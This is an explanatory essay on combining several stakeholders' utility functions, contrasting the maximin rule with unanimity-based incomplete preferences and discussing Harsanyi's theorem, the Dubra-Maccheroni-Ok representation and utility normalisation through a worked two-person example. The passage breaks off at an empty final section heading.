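# Combining the values of several stakeholders: the maximin rule and incomplete preferences

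## What are the two ways of combining several people's values?

When several people must choose one option together but value the options differently, they need a way to combine their values into a group ranking. Social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies collective decisions, often represents each stakeholder's values as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. A stakeholder is a person or agent whose values count in the decision. The collection of these functions is the group's utility set, and a rule turns it into a ranking.

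The best-known rule for combining several people's values adds up their scores, but two others do not. The maximin rule ranks each option by the lowest score that any stakeholder gives it. The unanimity rule ranks one option at least as high as another only if every stakeholder does, and otherwise leaves the two unranked, so the group ends up with incomplete preferences. Both rules seem to give every stakeholder a veto, but of different kinds. Under maximin, one low score gives an option a low rank, while under unanimity, one objection blocks a ranking. An example with two people and two options is enough to show the difference.

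| Option | Alice | Bob | Lowest score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Maximin picks Y, even though Bob prefers X, because the lowest value under Y (Bob's 2) is higher than the lowest value under X (Alice's 1). Under the unanimity rule, Bob's objection stops the group from ranking Y above X, and Alice's objection stops it from ranking X above Y, so the pair stays unranked. A commenter on the forum post *Why Subagents?* used these exact numbers to draw the same contrast.

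### Where the scores come from

The numbers represent how each person would gamble as well as which outcomes they prefer. If they represented only the order of preference, Alice's 1 and 3 could just as well be 1 and 300. A lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities, and its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. A fair coin flip between X and Y therefore has an expected utility of 2 for Alice and 2.5 for Bob.

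In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which a person's preferences fit this formula. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), preferences fit it exactly when they satisfy four axioms. A third option, Z, helps illustrate the axioms. It gives Alice 0 and Bob 1, so both like it least.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, Alice either prefers one or ranks them equally. *Transitivity* requires that if she prefers Y to X and X to Z, she also prefers Y to Z. *Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Since Alice prefers Y to X, she must also prefer a coin flip between Y and Z to a coin flip between X and Z. *Continuity* requires that for any option ranked between two others, some lottery over those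 two is equally good. For Alice, a one-in-three chance of Y, with Z otherwise, is as good as X for certain.

Of the four axioms, completeness and independence matter most for the two rules, and both have critics. Many philosophers deny that a rational person must have a view on every pair of options, though most decision theorists still want it to be possible to fill in the missing views without violating the other axioms. A famous example by the economist Maurice Allais challenges independence. Many people choose a certain prize over a slightly risky larger one, but switch to the larger prize when the same change to both lotteries makes winning nothing likely in each. This violates independence, yet people who do it often don't feel irrational.

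The continuity example also explains what Alice's numbers mean. If Z is worth 0, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 3, then X lies a third of the way from Z to Y. This means she is indifferent between X and a gamble with a one-third chance of Y and a two-thirds chance of Z. Scores of 5, 15 and 35 for Z, X and Y would describe her preferences equally well, because X would still lie a third of the way up. Her preferences determine her utility function except for its zero and its unit, which can be chosen freely, as they can for a temperature scale such as Celsius or Fahrenheit.

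### Comparing Alice's score with Bob's

This freedom is harmless when Alice chooses for herself, but it becomes a problem when someone compares her scores with Bob's. If she adds 2 to all her scores, her preferences over every lottery stay the same, but X now scores 3 for her and 3 for Bob, Y scores 5 for her and 2 for Bob, and maximin switches from Y to X. If Bob instead triples all his scores, the sum switches from Y to X, by 10 to 9, while maximin still picks Y. Neither change affects the unanimity rule, which depends only on which option each person prefers.

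Maximin and the sum both need a common scale, a way of measuring utilities that makes one person's score comparable with another's. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes the kinds of comparison they require. Adding requires comparing differences, such as whether a change would help Alice more than it hurts Bob, while maximin requires comparing levels, such as whether Alice under X is worse off than Bob under Y. Harsanyi's example of a difference comparison is giving a spare concert ticket to whichever friend would enjoy it most.

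He also shows that with von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, anyone who can compare utility levels can also compare differences. A group that knows enough to apply maximin therefore knows enough to add utilities, so if it chooses not to add them, it must have a reason other than missing information.

Preferences alone aren't enough to compare one person's gains with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people can rank every lottery identically while one finds the top option a dream come true and the other finds it the best of a bad lot. The economist Lionel Robbins was an influential sceptic of such comparisons. Harsanyi thought the sceptics exaggerated, because people compare others' gains and losses whenever they decide whom to help, and a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He conceded that some cases are hard, such as judging how much pleasure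 the admirers of a very esoteric art form get from it. His answer seems right for ordinary goods and misfortunes, but it leaves the group relying on somebody's estimate, and Bob has good reason to dispute an estimate that deprives him of X.

### The Pareto principle and Harsanyi's theorem

The Pareto principle connects the stakeholders' rankings to the group's without any common scale. If every stakeholder ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the group. Alice and Bob both rank X and Y above Z, so the group must rank X and Y at least as high as Z. They disagree about whether X is better than Y, so the principle doesn't determine how the group ranks those two.

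Under the unanimity rule, the group ranks options only where the Pareto principle requires it to. Maximin also satisfies the principle, since raising everyone's score cannot lower the lowest one. But it fails a stronger version, which also requires the group to strictly prefer an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. If Alice's score for Y rose from 3 to 4, the lowest score would still be Bob's 2, so maximin would give her gain no weight.

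The benchmark for work on combining utilities has long been a theorem from John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). If every stakeholder satisfies the expected-utility axioms, as Alice and Bob do, and the group satisfies both those axioms and the Pareto principle, then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities. Neither maximin nor unanimity is a weighted sum, so each must break one of these conditions.

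*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people that uses two coin flips. Suppose Alice and Bob each want some item and care only about getting their own. On the first flip, heads gives both of them their item and tails gives neither. On the second, heads gives only Alice her item and tails gives only Bob his. Each person has an even chance of getting their item on both flips, so each is indifferent between the flips, and by the Pareto principle the group must be too.

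But the group also values a lottery at its expected utility. If serving neither is worth 0 to the group, half the value of serving both must equal half the value of serving Alice alone plus half the value of serving Bob alone, so serving both is worth the sum of the other two. When only Alice's outcome varies, the group must rank the options as she does, so the value it assigns to her part is her own utility multiplied by a constant, which is her weight.

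An egalitarian may reject the first step of this argument, because one flip guarantees that Alice and Bob end up equal and the other guarantees that they don't. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves notes that people who think equality is valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject a Pareto principle applied to lotteries. Others accept the principle but doubt that a group's ranking has to satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

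With equal weights, X gets 4 and Y gets 5, so the sum agrees with maximin here. But the theorem does not imply that the weights are equal. Harsanyi's basic condition, as Mongin (1994) restates it, is only that the group is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. Under that condition alone, Bob's weight could be negative, and the group would then count his gain as a loss. According to *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022), the ordinary Pareto principle rules out negative weights. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) uses the stronger version of the principle to make every weight positive.

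Even so, the weights remain open. If they add up to 1, Y wins when Alice's weight exceeds one third and X wins when it is lower. D'Aspremont and Mongin reach equal weights only by adding an anonymity axiom, which makes it irrelevant who holds which score. In this example, anonymity makes X exactly as good as an option that gives Alice 3 and Bob 1. Y is better than that option for Bob and equally good for Alice. So anyone who accepts a common scale, anonymity and the stronger Pareto principle has to rank Y above X, even without adding up any scores, though Bob can still reject the common scale.

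Harsanyi took the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem concerns sums of von Neumann and Morgenstern utilities, and that nothing in it equates those utilities with well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning until decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is largely verbal. But she accepts a separate objection, that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum of well-being because each person's unit is arbitrary. Even a formula with no explicit weights can give people any relative weights, depending on the units chosen. This second objection is the one that matters for Alice and Bob, because the result in their case depends on the weights.

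### Unranked is not the same as tied

Under the unanimity rule, X and Y are incomparable rather than tied. Two options are incomparable when the group ranks neither at least as high as the other, whereas the group is indifferent between them when it ranks each at least as high as the other. The unanimity rule yields indifference only when every stakeholder is indifferent, and here nobody is.

A small improvement to one option shows whether two options are tied or incomparable. Let X⁺ be a version of X that gives Alice 1.1 and Bob 3.1, slightly more than X gives each of them. If the group uses a weighted sum with one third of the weight on Alice, X and Y tie at 2⅓, and any improvement breaks the tie, so X⁺ beats Y. Under the unanimity rule, the group ranks X⁺ above X because both people prefer it, but X⁺ and Y remain incomparable because Alice still scores Y far higher. If X and Y had been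 tied under this rule, X⁺ would have to rank above Y by transitivity.

The distinction is easy to miss because a group that has not ranked two options still ends up with one of them. Some economists define preference by what people choose, which makes preferences automatically complete. If preference is instead a judgement about which option is better, choosing X over Y need not mean judging X better. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok take the second view in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001). In the 2002 version, they give groups as one reason for this view, since a coalition whose members have different aims is a single decision maker with several utility functions.

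### Which axiom each rule gives up

The unanimity rule gives up completeness but keeps transitivity and independence. It keeps independence because each stakeholder's own ranking satisfies it. If Alice and Bob both prefer one option to another, both still do after the two options are mixed with the same third option in the same proportions, and so does the group. The rule satisfies continuity only in a different form. The version above requires a single lottery exactly as good as the option in the middle, and Alice and Bob may need different ones. To match X with a lottery over X⁺ and Z, Alice needs a 10-in-11 chance of X⁺ and Bob a 20-in-21 chance. The rule does guarantee that rankings hold in the limit. If one lottery ranks at least as high as another while the probabilities in both approach some final values, it still does at those values. Dubra and colleagues prove a converse, that under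 suitable conditions any incomplete ranking that satisfies transitivity, independence and this second form of continuity comes from unanimity over some utility set.

Maximin, applied to expected utilities, violates independence but satisfies the other axioms. It ranks every pair of options. Under independence, a lottery can't rank above both of its possible outcomes, but a lottery with a two-in-three chance of Y and a one-in-three chance of X gives Alice and Bob an expected utility of 2⅓ each, so maximin ranks it above both X and Y.

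Danan explains that completeness lets a group's preferences guide every decision it has to make, and independence keeps that guidance coherent. He proves that a group cannot have both, given the Pareto principle and some further conditions, if it must allow for stakeholders whose own preferences are incomplete. Alice and Bob both have complete preferences, so they don't have to give up either property. A weighted sum would satisfy every axiom if they could agree on the weights. If they can't, they can use the unanimity rule, which needs no weights but leaves X and Y unranked. Maximin gives them a decision without weights, but Bob has to accept that his 2 is really more than Alice's 1.

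## How does a set of utility functions represent incomplete preferences?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory, thought it "very dubious" whether the completeness axiom was an appropriate idealisation of reality, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas note in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021). Aumann developed the first systematic theory without the axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He thought that all the expected-utility axioms describe real people badly, but he found only completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

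His reasons are that some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, others are too complex for her to have an honest view, and on others she may have only a rough view. In his example, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the lottery if those chances are swapped, but won't name the exact probability at which her preference changes. Refusing to name it doesn't seem to break any rule of rationality.

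The same mathematics covers incomplete preferences in individuals and in groups. Aumann had a single person in mind, as did the economist Truman Bewley, who in 1986 applied the idea to people unsure of the probabilities. Bewley assumed that they keep the status quo unless they rank an alternative above it. A group such as Alice and Bob can have incomplete preferences even when no member is undecided. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) gives environmental policy and healthcare as examples, where it is common to rank options by the Pareto principle. Someone buying a car is in between, since she is one person but may rank the cars differently by price, fuel efficiency, safety and style.

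### Why one function is not enough

Aumann looked for a single utility function that respects an incomplete ranking. Such a function must give one lottery a higher expected utility than another whenever the ranking puts it strictly higher, and must give two lotteries equal expected utility whenever the ranking ties them. The sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities does this, giving 4 for X, 5 for Y and 1 for Z. So does Alice's utility plus three times Bob's, which gives 10, 9 and 3. These two functions rank X and Y in opposite orders, although the group ranks neither above the other.

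Evren (2012), *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains that if an option maximises such a function, the group ranks no other available option above it. But the function also ranks every pair of options that the group leaves unranked, so nobody can work out from it which comparisons the group actually makes. Aumann (1964) corrected an error in his original paper, in a note also titled *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He withdrew the general form of one theorem and showed that it holds when a finite number of linear functions define the ranking, as Alice's and Bob's do, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

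Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok solved the problem of the gaps by using a set of functions. Take a finite list of outcomes and a ranking of all the lotteries over them, and write p ≿ q when the ranking puts lottery p at least as high as lottery q. Their theorem, published in 2004, requires four things of the ranking:

- Every lottery ranks at least as high as itself.
- The ranking is transitive.
- Independence holds in both directions. If p ≿ q, the same is true after mixing both with a third lottery in the same proportion, and if it is true after the mixing, it was true before.
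- The ranking is continuous. If a mixture of p and q ranks at least as high as the same mixture of r and s for a series of proportions that approach some limit, it does so at the limit too.

A ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is a utility set U such that

p ≿ q if and only if E(p, u) ≥ E(q, u) for every u in U,

where E(p, u) is the expected utility of p according to the function u. Completeness appears nowhere. If U has only one function, the ranking is complete and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

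The choice of continuity condition matters more when there are infinitely many outcomes. The original theorem covers some infinite cases, such as every sum of money between zero and a hundred pounds, but it requires that a ranking that holds throughout a sequence of lotteries also holds in the limit. McCarthy and colleagues prove that a condition that checks only mixtures of two lotteries at a time is too weak in such cases. Dubra and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds when each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes. Leonetti shows that it does if all the outcomes can be listed one after another, and that it fails if there are too many to list. These complications don't affect a group choosing from a short list.

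### How the proof works

A ranking by unanimity satisfies transitivity, independence and continuity because each stakeholder's own ranking does. Proving the converse is harder, because it requires finding a set of utility functions given only a ranking with these properties.

The first step is to look at switches between lotteries. Suppose the group considers switching from a coin flip between Y and Z to a coin flip between X and Z. The switch raises the probability of X by 1/2, lowers the probability of Y by 1/2, and leaves the probability of Z unchanged. Independence makes the shared chance of Z irrelevant, so the group must judge this switch as it judges a switch from Y for certain to X for certain. In general, the group must judge two switches alike if they change the probabilities in the same proportions. The set of acceptable switches therefore determines the whole ranking, where a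 switch from q to p is acceptable if p ≿ q.

The acceptable switches form a convex cone, which means that any positive multiple of an acceptable switch is acceptable, and so is the sum of any two. The argument just given establishes the first property. The second follows from independence and transitivity. If p ≿ q and r ≿ s, then by independence a coin flip between p and r ranks at least as high as one between q and r, which ranks at least as high as one between q and s. By transitivity, the first flip ranks at least as high as the last. Continuity makes the cone closed, which means that it includes its own boundary. Leonetti points out that the technical difficulty in theorems of this kind is proving that the cone is closed.

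The last step uses the standard geometric fact that a closed convex cone is the intersection of a set of half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary (a hyperplane) through the origin. To specify one, one gives each outcome a coefficient, multiplies the change in each outcome's probability by its coefficient, and requires the total to be zero or more. That total is the change in expected utility when the coefficients are the utilities, so every half-space that contains the cone supplies a utility function. If the group does not rank p at least as high as q, the switch from q to p lies outside the cone. Some half-space that contains the cone therefore excludes this switch, and its utility function gives p a lower expected utility than q.

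For example, suppose a switch changes the probability of X by a and the probability of Y by b. The probability of Z must then change by −a − b. Alice's utilities for X, Y and Z are 1, 3 and 0, so the switch changes her expected utility by a + 3b. Bob's are 3, 2 and 1, so it changes his by 2a + b. The group accepts the switch when both a + 3b and 2a + b are at least zero.

| Switch | a | b | Change for Alice | Change for Bob | Acceptable? |
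|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Z to X | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Yes |
| From X to Y | −1 | 1 | +2 | −1 | No |
| From Y to X | 1 | −1 | −2 | +1 | No |
| From a ⅓ chance of Y (otherwise Z) to X | 1 | −⅓ | 0 | +1⅔ | Yes, just |
| From a ½ chance of X (otherwise Z) to Y | −½ | 1 | +2½ | 0 | Yes, just |

On a graph of a against b, the acceptable switches form a wedge, and the last two rows of the table lie on its two edges.

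An outsider who knows the group's ranking but has never heard of Alice or Bob can recover both of their utility functions from it. She finds that the group ranks X at least as high as a gamble between Y and Z as long as the chance of Y is at most a third. When the chance is exactly a third, some utility function must value X and the gamble equally. Setting Z at 0 and Y at 3 puts X at 1, which are Alice's utilities. The outsider also finds that the group ranks Y at least as high as a gamble between X and Z as long as the chance of X is at most a half. Setting Z at 1 and X at 3 puts Y at 2, which are Bob's utilities.

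With more outcomes, the cone has more dimensions and may need many more functions. Four outcomes are enough to allow a cone with a round cross-section, which no finite number of flat boundaries can produce. So the utility set can be infinite even when there are few outcomes, as Evren also notes.

### What the ranking reveals about the functions

The outsider recovered Alice's and Bob's exact numbers only because she happened to choose the same zeros and units as they did. The ranking doesn't determine the zero or unit of either function, so it can't provide a common scale.

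The outsider also can't tell from the ranking how many people are in the group. Suppose Carol joins, and her utility is Alice's plus three times Bob's, so that she scores X at 10, Y at 9 and Z at 3. Carol accepts every switch that Alice and Bob both accept, because her change in utility is a positively weighted sum of theirs. She could change the group's ranking only by vetoing such a switch, so the ranking stays the same. It would also stay the same if the group added a thousand more people like Carol, each with different positive weights.

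Adding Dan, by contrast, changes the group's preferences. He scores X at 1, Y at 10 and Z at 0, so he ranks the outcomes in the same order as Alice, but no positively weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities matches his. Before he joins, the group ranks X above a gamble that gives Y with probability ¼ and Z otherwise. Dan values that gamble at 2½ and X at 1, so he prefers the gamble, and the group no longer ranks either option above the other.

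By the uniqueness part of the theorem, two utility sets produce the same ranking exactly when they expand into the same collection of functions. To expand a set, we add every positive multiple of its functions, every version shifted by a constant, every sum of these, and every limit. In the case of Alice and Bob, any finite set that represents their ranking must include both of their functions, up to a change of scale, because these form the two edges of the wedge. Any other functions in the set can be removed without changing the ranking.

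The maximin choice depends on who is in the group as well as on the scale of their scores. Suppose Carol subtracts 9 from all her scores before she joins, leaving her with 1 for X and 0 for Y. Her 0 is now the lowest score for Y, and the maximin choice switches from Y to X, even though she agrees with Alice and Bob wherever they agree with each other.

### Strict preferences

The group strictly prefers one option to another if it ranks the first at least as high as the second but not the reverse. Under unanimity, this happens when nobody thinks the first is worse and at least one person thinks it is better. For example, Alice is indifferent between X and a one-third chance of Y, and Bob prefers X, so the group strictly prefers X.

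Maximising one function at a time therefore may not give choices that are acceptable to the group. Alice's function rates X and the gamble equally, so maximising it could lead the group to choose the gamble, even though it strictly prefers X. Evren proves that every compact utility set contains at least one function that ties some pair the group ranks strictly, unless the ranking is complete or has no strict preferences. For a finite list of outcomes, a compact set is one in which the numbers stay within bounds and which includes its own limits.

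A set that isn't compact can avoid such ties. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, describe a construction that works for any finite list of outcomes. For Alice and Bob, it amounts to replacing each person's utility with a family of functions. Each function is that person's utility plus a positive multiple of the sum of both utilities, and the family includes every positive multiple, however small. Every function in Alice's family gives Bob's utility some weight, so none of them ties X with the gamble. The ranking stays the same because if every function in Alice's family gives one option at least as much utility as another, then so does Alice's own utility, which is the limit as the multiple shrinks to zero.

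But the new set excludes that limit, so maximising its functions one by one can miss an option that the group could reasonably choose. This can happen when the available lotteries form a region with a smoothly curved edge. Alice's favourite may then be an option that nothing else beats, while every function in the new set picks a point slightly further along the edge, where Bob does better. This problem does not arise when the group chooses among a finite list of options and the lotteries over them, a case that Evren credits to Aumann.

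Evren's own theorem uses a different rule, under which the group strictly prefers one lottery to another only when *every* function gives it a higher value, and is indifferent only when every function gives the two equal values. He shows that a compact utility set can represent a ranking in this way exactly when strict preferences satisfy independence and persist after any sufficiently small change to either lottery, and indifference meets a few further conditions. If the available lotteries include all their own mixtures and the utility set includes all weighted averages of its functions, the lotteries that nothing beats are exactly those that maximise some function in the set.

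The drawback of this convenience is that X and the gamble become incomparable for Alice and Bob, even though Bob would gain from X and Alice would lose nothing. Evren acknowledges that his version fails to respect the Pareto order in such cases, but he considers this acceptable if the theorem is used as an analytical tool rather than a standard for good decisions. A group that wants to do right by its members needs such a standard, so it should stay with the version by Dubra and colleagues. Evren compares their version to a coalition of distinct people who respect the Pareto principle, and his own to a single person with several possible selves, each of which might guide her actual choices.

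### The small-improvement test

It can be hard to tell whether a single undecided person finds two options incomparable or tied, because she expresses no preference in either case. The small-improvement test that showed X and Y to be incomparable for the group can also distinguish the two cases for her.

Suppose a set of two utility functions represents the preferences of Aumann's cocoa drinker. Both give coffee 0 and tea 100, but one gives cocoa 40 and the other gives it 60. Under both functions, the expected utility of a lottery between coffee and tea equals its percentage chance of tea. She prefers cocoa if the chance of tea is 40% or less, and the lottery if it is 60% or more. In between, the functions rank the two differently, so she can't compare them. Raising the chance of tea from 45% to 55% raises the lottery's expected utility under both functions, but she still can't compare it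 with cocoa, so the two were not tied at 45%.

A person with complete preferences has a single break-even point here, but this drinker has a band that runs from the lowest break-even point of any function in the set to the highest. The improvement in the test has to be small compared with this band. If the chance of tea instead rises from 45% to 65%, she prefers the lottery, and an observer could mistake the earlier gap in her preferences for a tie.

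The test also depends on her honestly reporting what she thinks. If an experimenter forces her to choose each time, she may pick at random or out of habit, and her choices will look like preferences. A person who has an exact break-even point but doesn't know it may also hesitate over the same range of lotteries as someone who has none. The test therefore rules out a tie she is aware of, but it can't by itself show whether she lacks a preference or just hasn't discovered it.

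### Do the functions stand for real agents?

The theorem represents an incomplete ranking as unanimity among several complete ones. Critics argue that this doesn't show that a person with incomplete preferences consists of several smaller agents, each with a veto. They say she may leave options unranked because she lacks information or because comparing them would take more thought than it is worth. Aumann's own cases were of this sort.

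Defenders of the committee picture can accept this and still use the picture to describe the ranking, though not the mechanism behind it. Economists already use ordinary utility functions this way, without supposing that shoppers actually multiply utilities by probabilities. The description is informative because it rules out anyone whose preferences are cyclic or violate independence. But the ranking doesn't determine how many members the committee has. The same ranking fits Alice and Bob, or Alice, Bob and Carol, or the infinite families in Kurata and Nakamura's construction, so evidence for real inner agents would have to come from elsewhere.

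The members of an actual group exist before the ranking, so nobody has to infer them from it. The theorem describes how the group ranks its options, but not what it does about the options it leaves unranked. Because Alice and Bob are actual people, they can bargain over X and Y, and either might give way in return for something else. The cocoa drinker has nobody to bargain with, though she may still make up her mind.

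## What does it take to rank options by their worst score?

The unanimity rule leaves Alice and Bob to settle X and Y between themselves. Maximin ranks the pair for them by comparing lowest scores. One of the economists behind the unanimity theorem also worked out which rankings have this form. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, gives the conditions under which a ranking of lotteries has a utility set U such that

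p ≿ q if and only if the minimum of E(p, u) over U ≥ the minimum of E(q, u) over U.

The ranking has to meet four conditions:

- It is complete and transitive.
- It is continuous.
- It is convex. If two lotteries tie, any mixture of them ranks at least as high as either.
- Independence holds for mixtures with the best possible outcome.

The first two conditions let the group give every lottery a single number. Convexity explains why that number is a minimum. Under the reverse condition, where a mixture of tied lotteries never ranks above them, a group could rank options by their highest score instead. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, identify convexity and the last condition as the key axioms.

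The last condition keeps only a small part of independence, and Alice and Bob's example shows why. X gives them 1 and 3. A gamble with a one-third chance of Y, and Z otherwise, gives them 1 and 1⅓. Both options have a lowest score of 1, so maximin ties them. Mixing each option half and half with Y, the best of the three outcomes, breaks the tie. The first mixture gives Alice 2 and Bob 2½, and the second gives them 2 and 1⅔, so maximin prefers the first. In the second mixture, Bob is now worse off than Alice because adding Y raised her score more than his.

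Suppose there is a fourth outcome, W, which both of them score at 4. Mixing half and half with W instead raises both lowest scores to 2½, so the tie remains. W is an equal-score option, which means every function in the set gives it the same number. Mixing with it therefore moves everyone's score towards that number and never changes who is worst off. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, restates Maccheroni's theorem with functions that all agree on one fixed outcome. In a group like Alice and Bob's, the best outcome has to be an equal-score option, like W, for the fourth condition to hold.

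These conditions are enough for a geometric reason. By convexity and continuity, the lotteries that rank at least as high as a given lottery form a closed convex region. This region is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space supplies a utility function, as in the proof for unanimity. A lottery lies in the region when every one of these functions gives it at least some threshold score, which means that its lowest score reaches the threshold. By the fourth condition, the region for a different threshold has the same shape, shrunk towards the best outcome or stretched away from it, so the same functions work for every threshold.

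Maccheroni considered a single conservative decision maker who is unsure how good the outcomes are and ranks options by the worst of several evaluations. The evaluation functions are derived from her ranking, and they are already in matching units because rescaling only one of them could change that ranking. A group starts instead with its members' functions, so somebody has to supply the matching units.

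### Why a lottery can beat both of its outcomes

Suppose Alice and Bob can also choose a lottery that gives Y with probability t and X otherwise. Alice's expected utility is 1 + 2t, which rises with t, and Bob's is 3 − t, which falls.

| Chance of Y | Alice | Bob | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (X for certain) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ⅓ | 1⅔ | 2⅔ | 1⅔ |
| ⅔ | 2⅓ | 2⅓ | 2⅓ |
| 1 (Y for certain) | 3 | 2 | 2 |

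Alice's score is lower than Bob's until the two lines cross at t = ⅔, and Bob's is lower after that. Maximin therefore picks the lottery at the crossing point, where each of them scores 7/3, over both X and Y.

This is the violation of independence mentioned earlier. Maximin ranks Y above X. Mixing each of them with Y in the same proportion turns X into the lottery in the third row and leaves Y unchanged. Independence requires Y to rank above that lottery too, but maximin ranks the lottery higher, by 7/3 to 2.

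Cerreia-Vioglio points out that a strict preference for mixing departs from expected utility more seriously than the Allais paradox does. Allais's subjects violate independence, but their choices are compatible with betweenness, a weaker principle under which a mixture of two tied lotteries ties with both. A strict preference for mixing violates betweenness as well. He reports that Camerer and Ho reviewed nine earlier studies of betweenness and ran their own experiments. Almost all of the twenty experiments found consistent violations, and in half of them most violations fitted convexity. So some people do like to mix, although the other half of the experiments give convexity much less support.

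These subjects were choosing lotteries for themselves, so their preference for mixing is weak evidence about what a group should do. Alice and Bob have a different reason to mix. Choosing X or Y outright leaves one of them at a disadvantage known in advance, while a lottery gives them equal prospects, but only until someone draws it and they get X or Y.

### The weights behind the choice

A group that added up weighted utilities could also have chosen this lottery. To find the weights, we can rewrite the lowest score as a minimum over weights. If we divide a total weight of 1 between Alice and Bob, the weighted sum of their scores is smallest when all the weight is on whoever scores lower. Maximin therefore chooses the lottery whose smallest weighted sum is highest.

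Von Neumann's minimax theorem lets us do this in the reverse order. For each weight w on Alice, we find the best weighted sum the menu offers, and then choose the w that makes this best sum as small as possible. X has a weighted sum of w + 3(1 − w), or 3 − 2w. Y has 3w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + w. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at w = ⅓, where both are 7/3. The theorem guarantees that this is also the lowest score of the maximin lottery. Cerreia-Vioglio proves a version of this result for menus that contain every mixture of their own lotteries.

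The implied weights are ⅓ on Alice and ⅔ on Bob. With these weights, X, Y and every lottery between them tie, so the maximin choice is one of the best options but not the only one.

The weights also depend on which options are available. Suppose the group can always use lotteries, and let V be an option that gives Alice 4 and Bob 2.

| Menu | Maximin choice | Weight on Alice | Weight on Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
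| X and Z | X | 1 | 0 |
| Y and Z | Y | 0 | 1 |
| X, Y and Z | ⅓ X, ⅔ Y | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| X, Y, Z and V | ½ X, ½ V | ¼ | ¾ |

When the choice is a lottery, the weights come from the rate at which the group can trade one person's utility for the other's on that menu. Moving from X to Y gives Alice 2 for every 1 that Bob loses, so Bob gets twice her weight. Moving from X to V gives her 3 for every 1 he loses, so he gets three times her weight. In the first two rows there is nothing to trade, and the person with the lower score gets all the weight.

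A group that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, decides once how much weight to give Alice and Bob and uses those weights on every menu. On each of these menus, a maximin group's choice also maximizes some weighted sum, but the weights are not the same each time. In practice, this means the maximin group can't tell Bob how much his interests count until it knows what other options are available.

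### The choice of units

These numbers depend on the common scale. If we divide Bob's scores by three, which changes neither his preferences nor the unanimity rule's verdicts, he gives X 1, Y ⅔ and Z ⅓. The lowest score is now 1 for X and ⅔ for Y, so maximin switches from Y to X. There is also no longer a case for a lottery, because any chance of Y would bring Bob's expected score below 1.

A group can try to judge how well off each person really is, as Harsanyi recommended, or it can adopt a convention, most commonly 0–1 normalisation, which gives each person's worst available outcome a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. The person's attitude to gambles determines the scores in between. Dividing Bob's scores by three then has no effect, because the normalisation undoes it. Where the outcomes are sums of money, certainty equivalents are another common scale.

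Alice and Bob both rank Z last. If Z is unavailable, each person's worst outcome is the other's favourite.

| Option | Alice, with Z | Bob, with Z | Lowest | Alice, without Z | Bob, without Z | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | ⅓ | 1 | ⅓ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |

Y wins when Z is available. Without Z, X and Y tie, and they tie under the normalised sum too. The ranking of X and Y therefore depends on an option that nobody would choose.

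Adding a worse option can push the result either way. If the menu of X and Y gains an option that gives Alice 2 and Bob −7, Bob's scale extends down to −7. He then scores X at 1 and Y at 0.9, while Alice still scores X at 0 and Y at 1. Y wins because its worst score is 0.9 and X's is 0. If the extra option is instead terrible only for Alice, X wins for the same reason. Each person benefits when the menu includes options that are disastrous for the other, so whoever draws up the menu has considerable power over the result.

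Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, accept this dependence and try to say when it is legitimate. They use an axiom from the economist Yves Sprumont, under which adding an outcome must not change the ranking of the old options if everyone's best and worst outcomes stay the same. They call such additions inessential. Adding Z is essential, since it gives both people a new worst outcome. They argue that a new extreme can turn an old option into a compromise, and that the group may reasonably take this into account. Sprumont's axiom, together with the Pareto principle and continuity, leads to 0–1 normalisation.

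The defence works best when the extremes are real possibilities. When X and Y are the only serious candidates, there seems to be little reason for Bob to lose because of an option that everyone has already dismissed. The convention also gives everybody the same range, however much they have at stake. If Alice's best and worst outcomes are recovering from an illness and dying of it, and Bob's are two brands of tea, both people's scores run from 0 to 1. Kurata and Nakamura describe the normalised score as a measure of how satisfied a person is relative to the best possible outcome, so on that reading the equal ranges are intended. But the score doesn't measure who is worse off, which is what most people who favour maximin want to know.

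### Between the sum and the minimum

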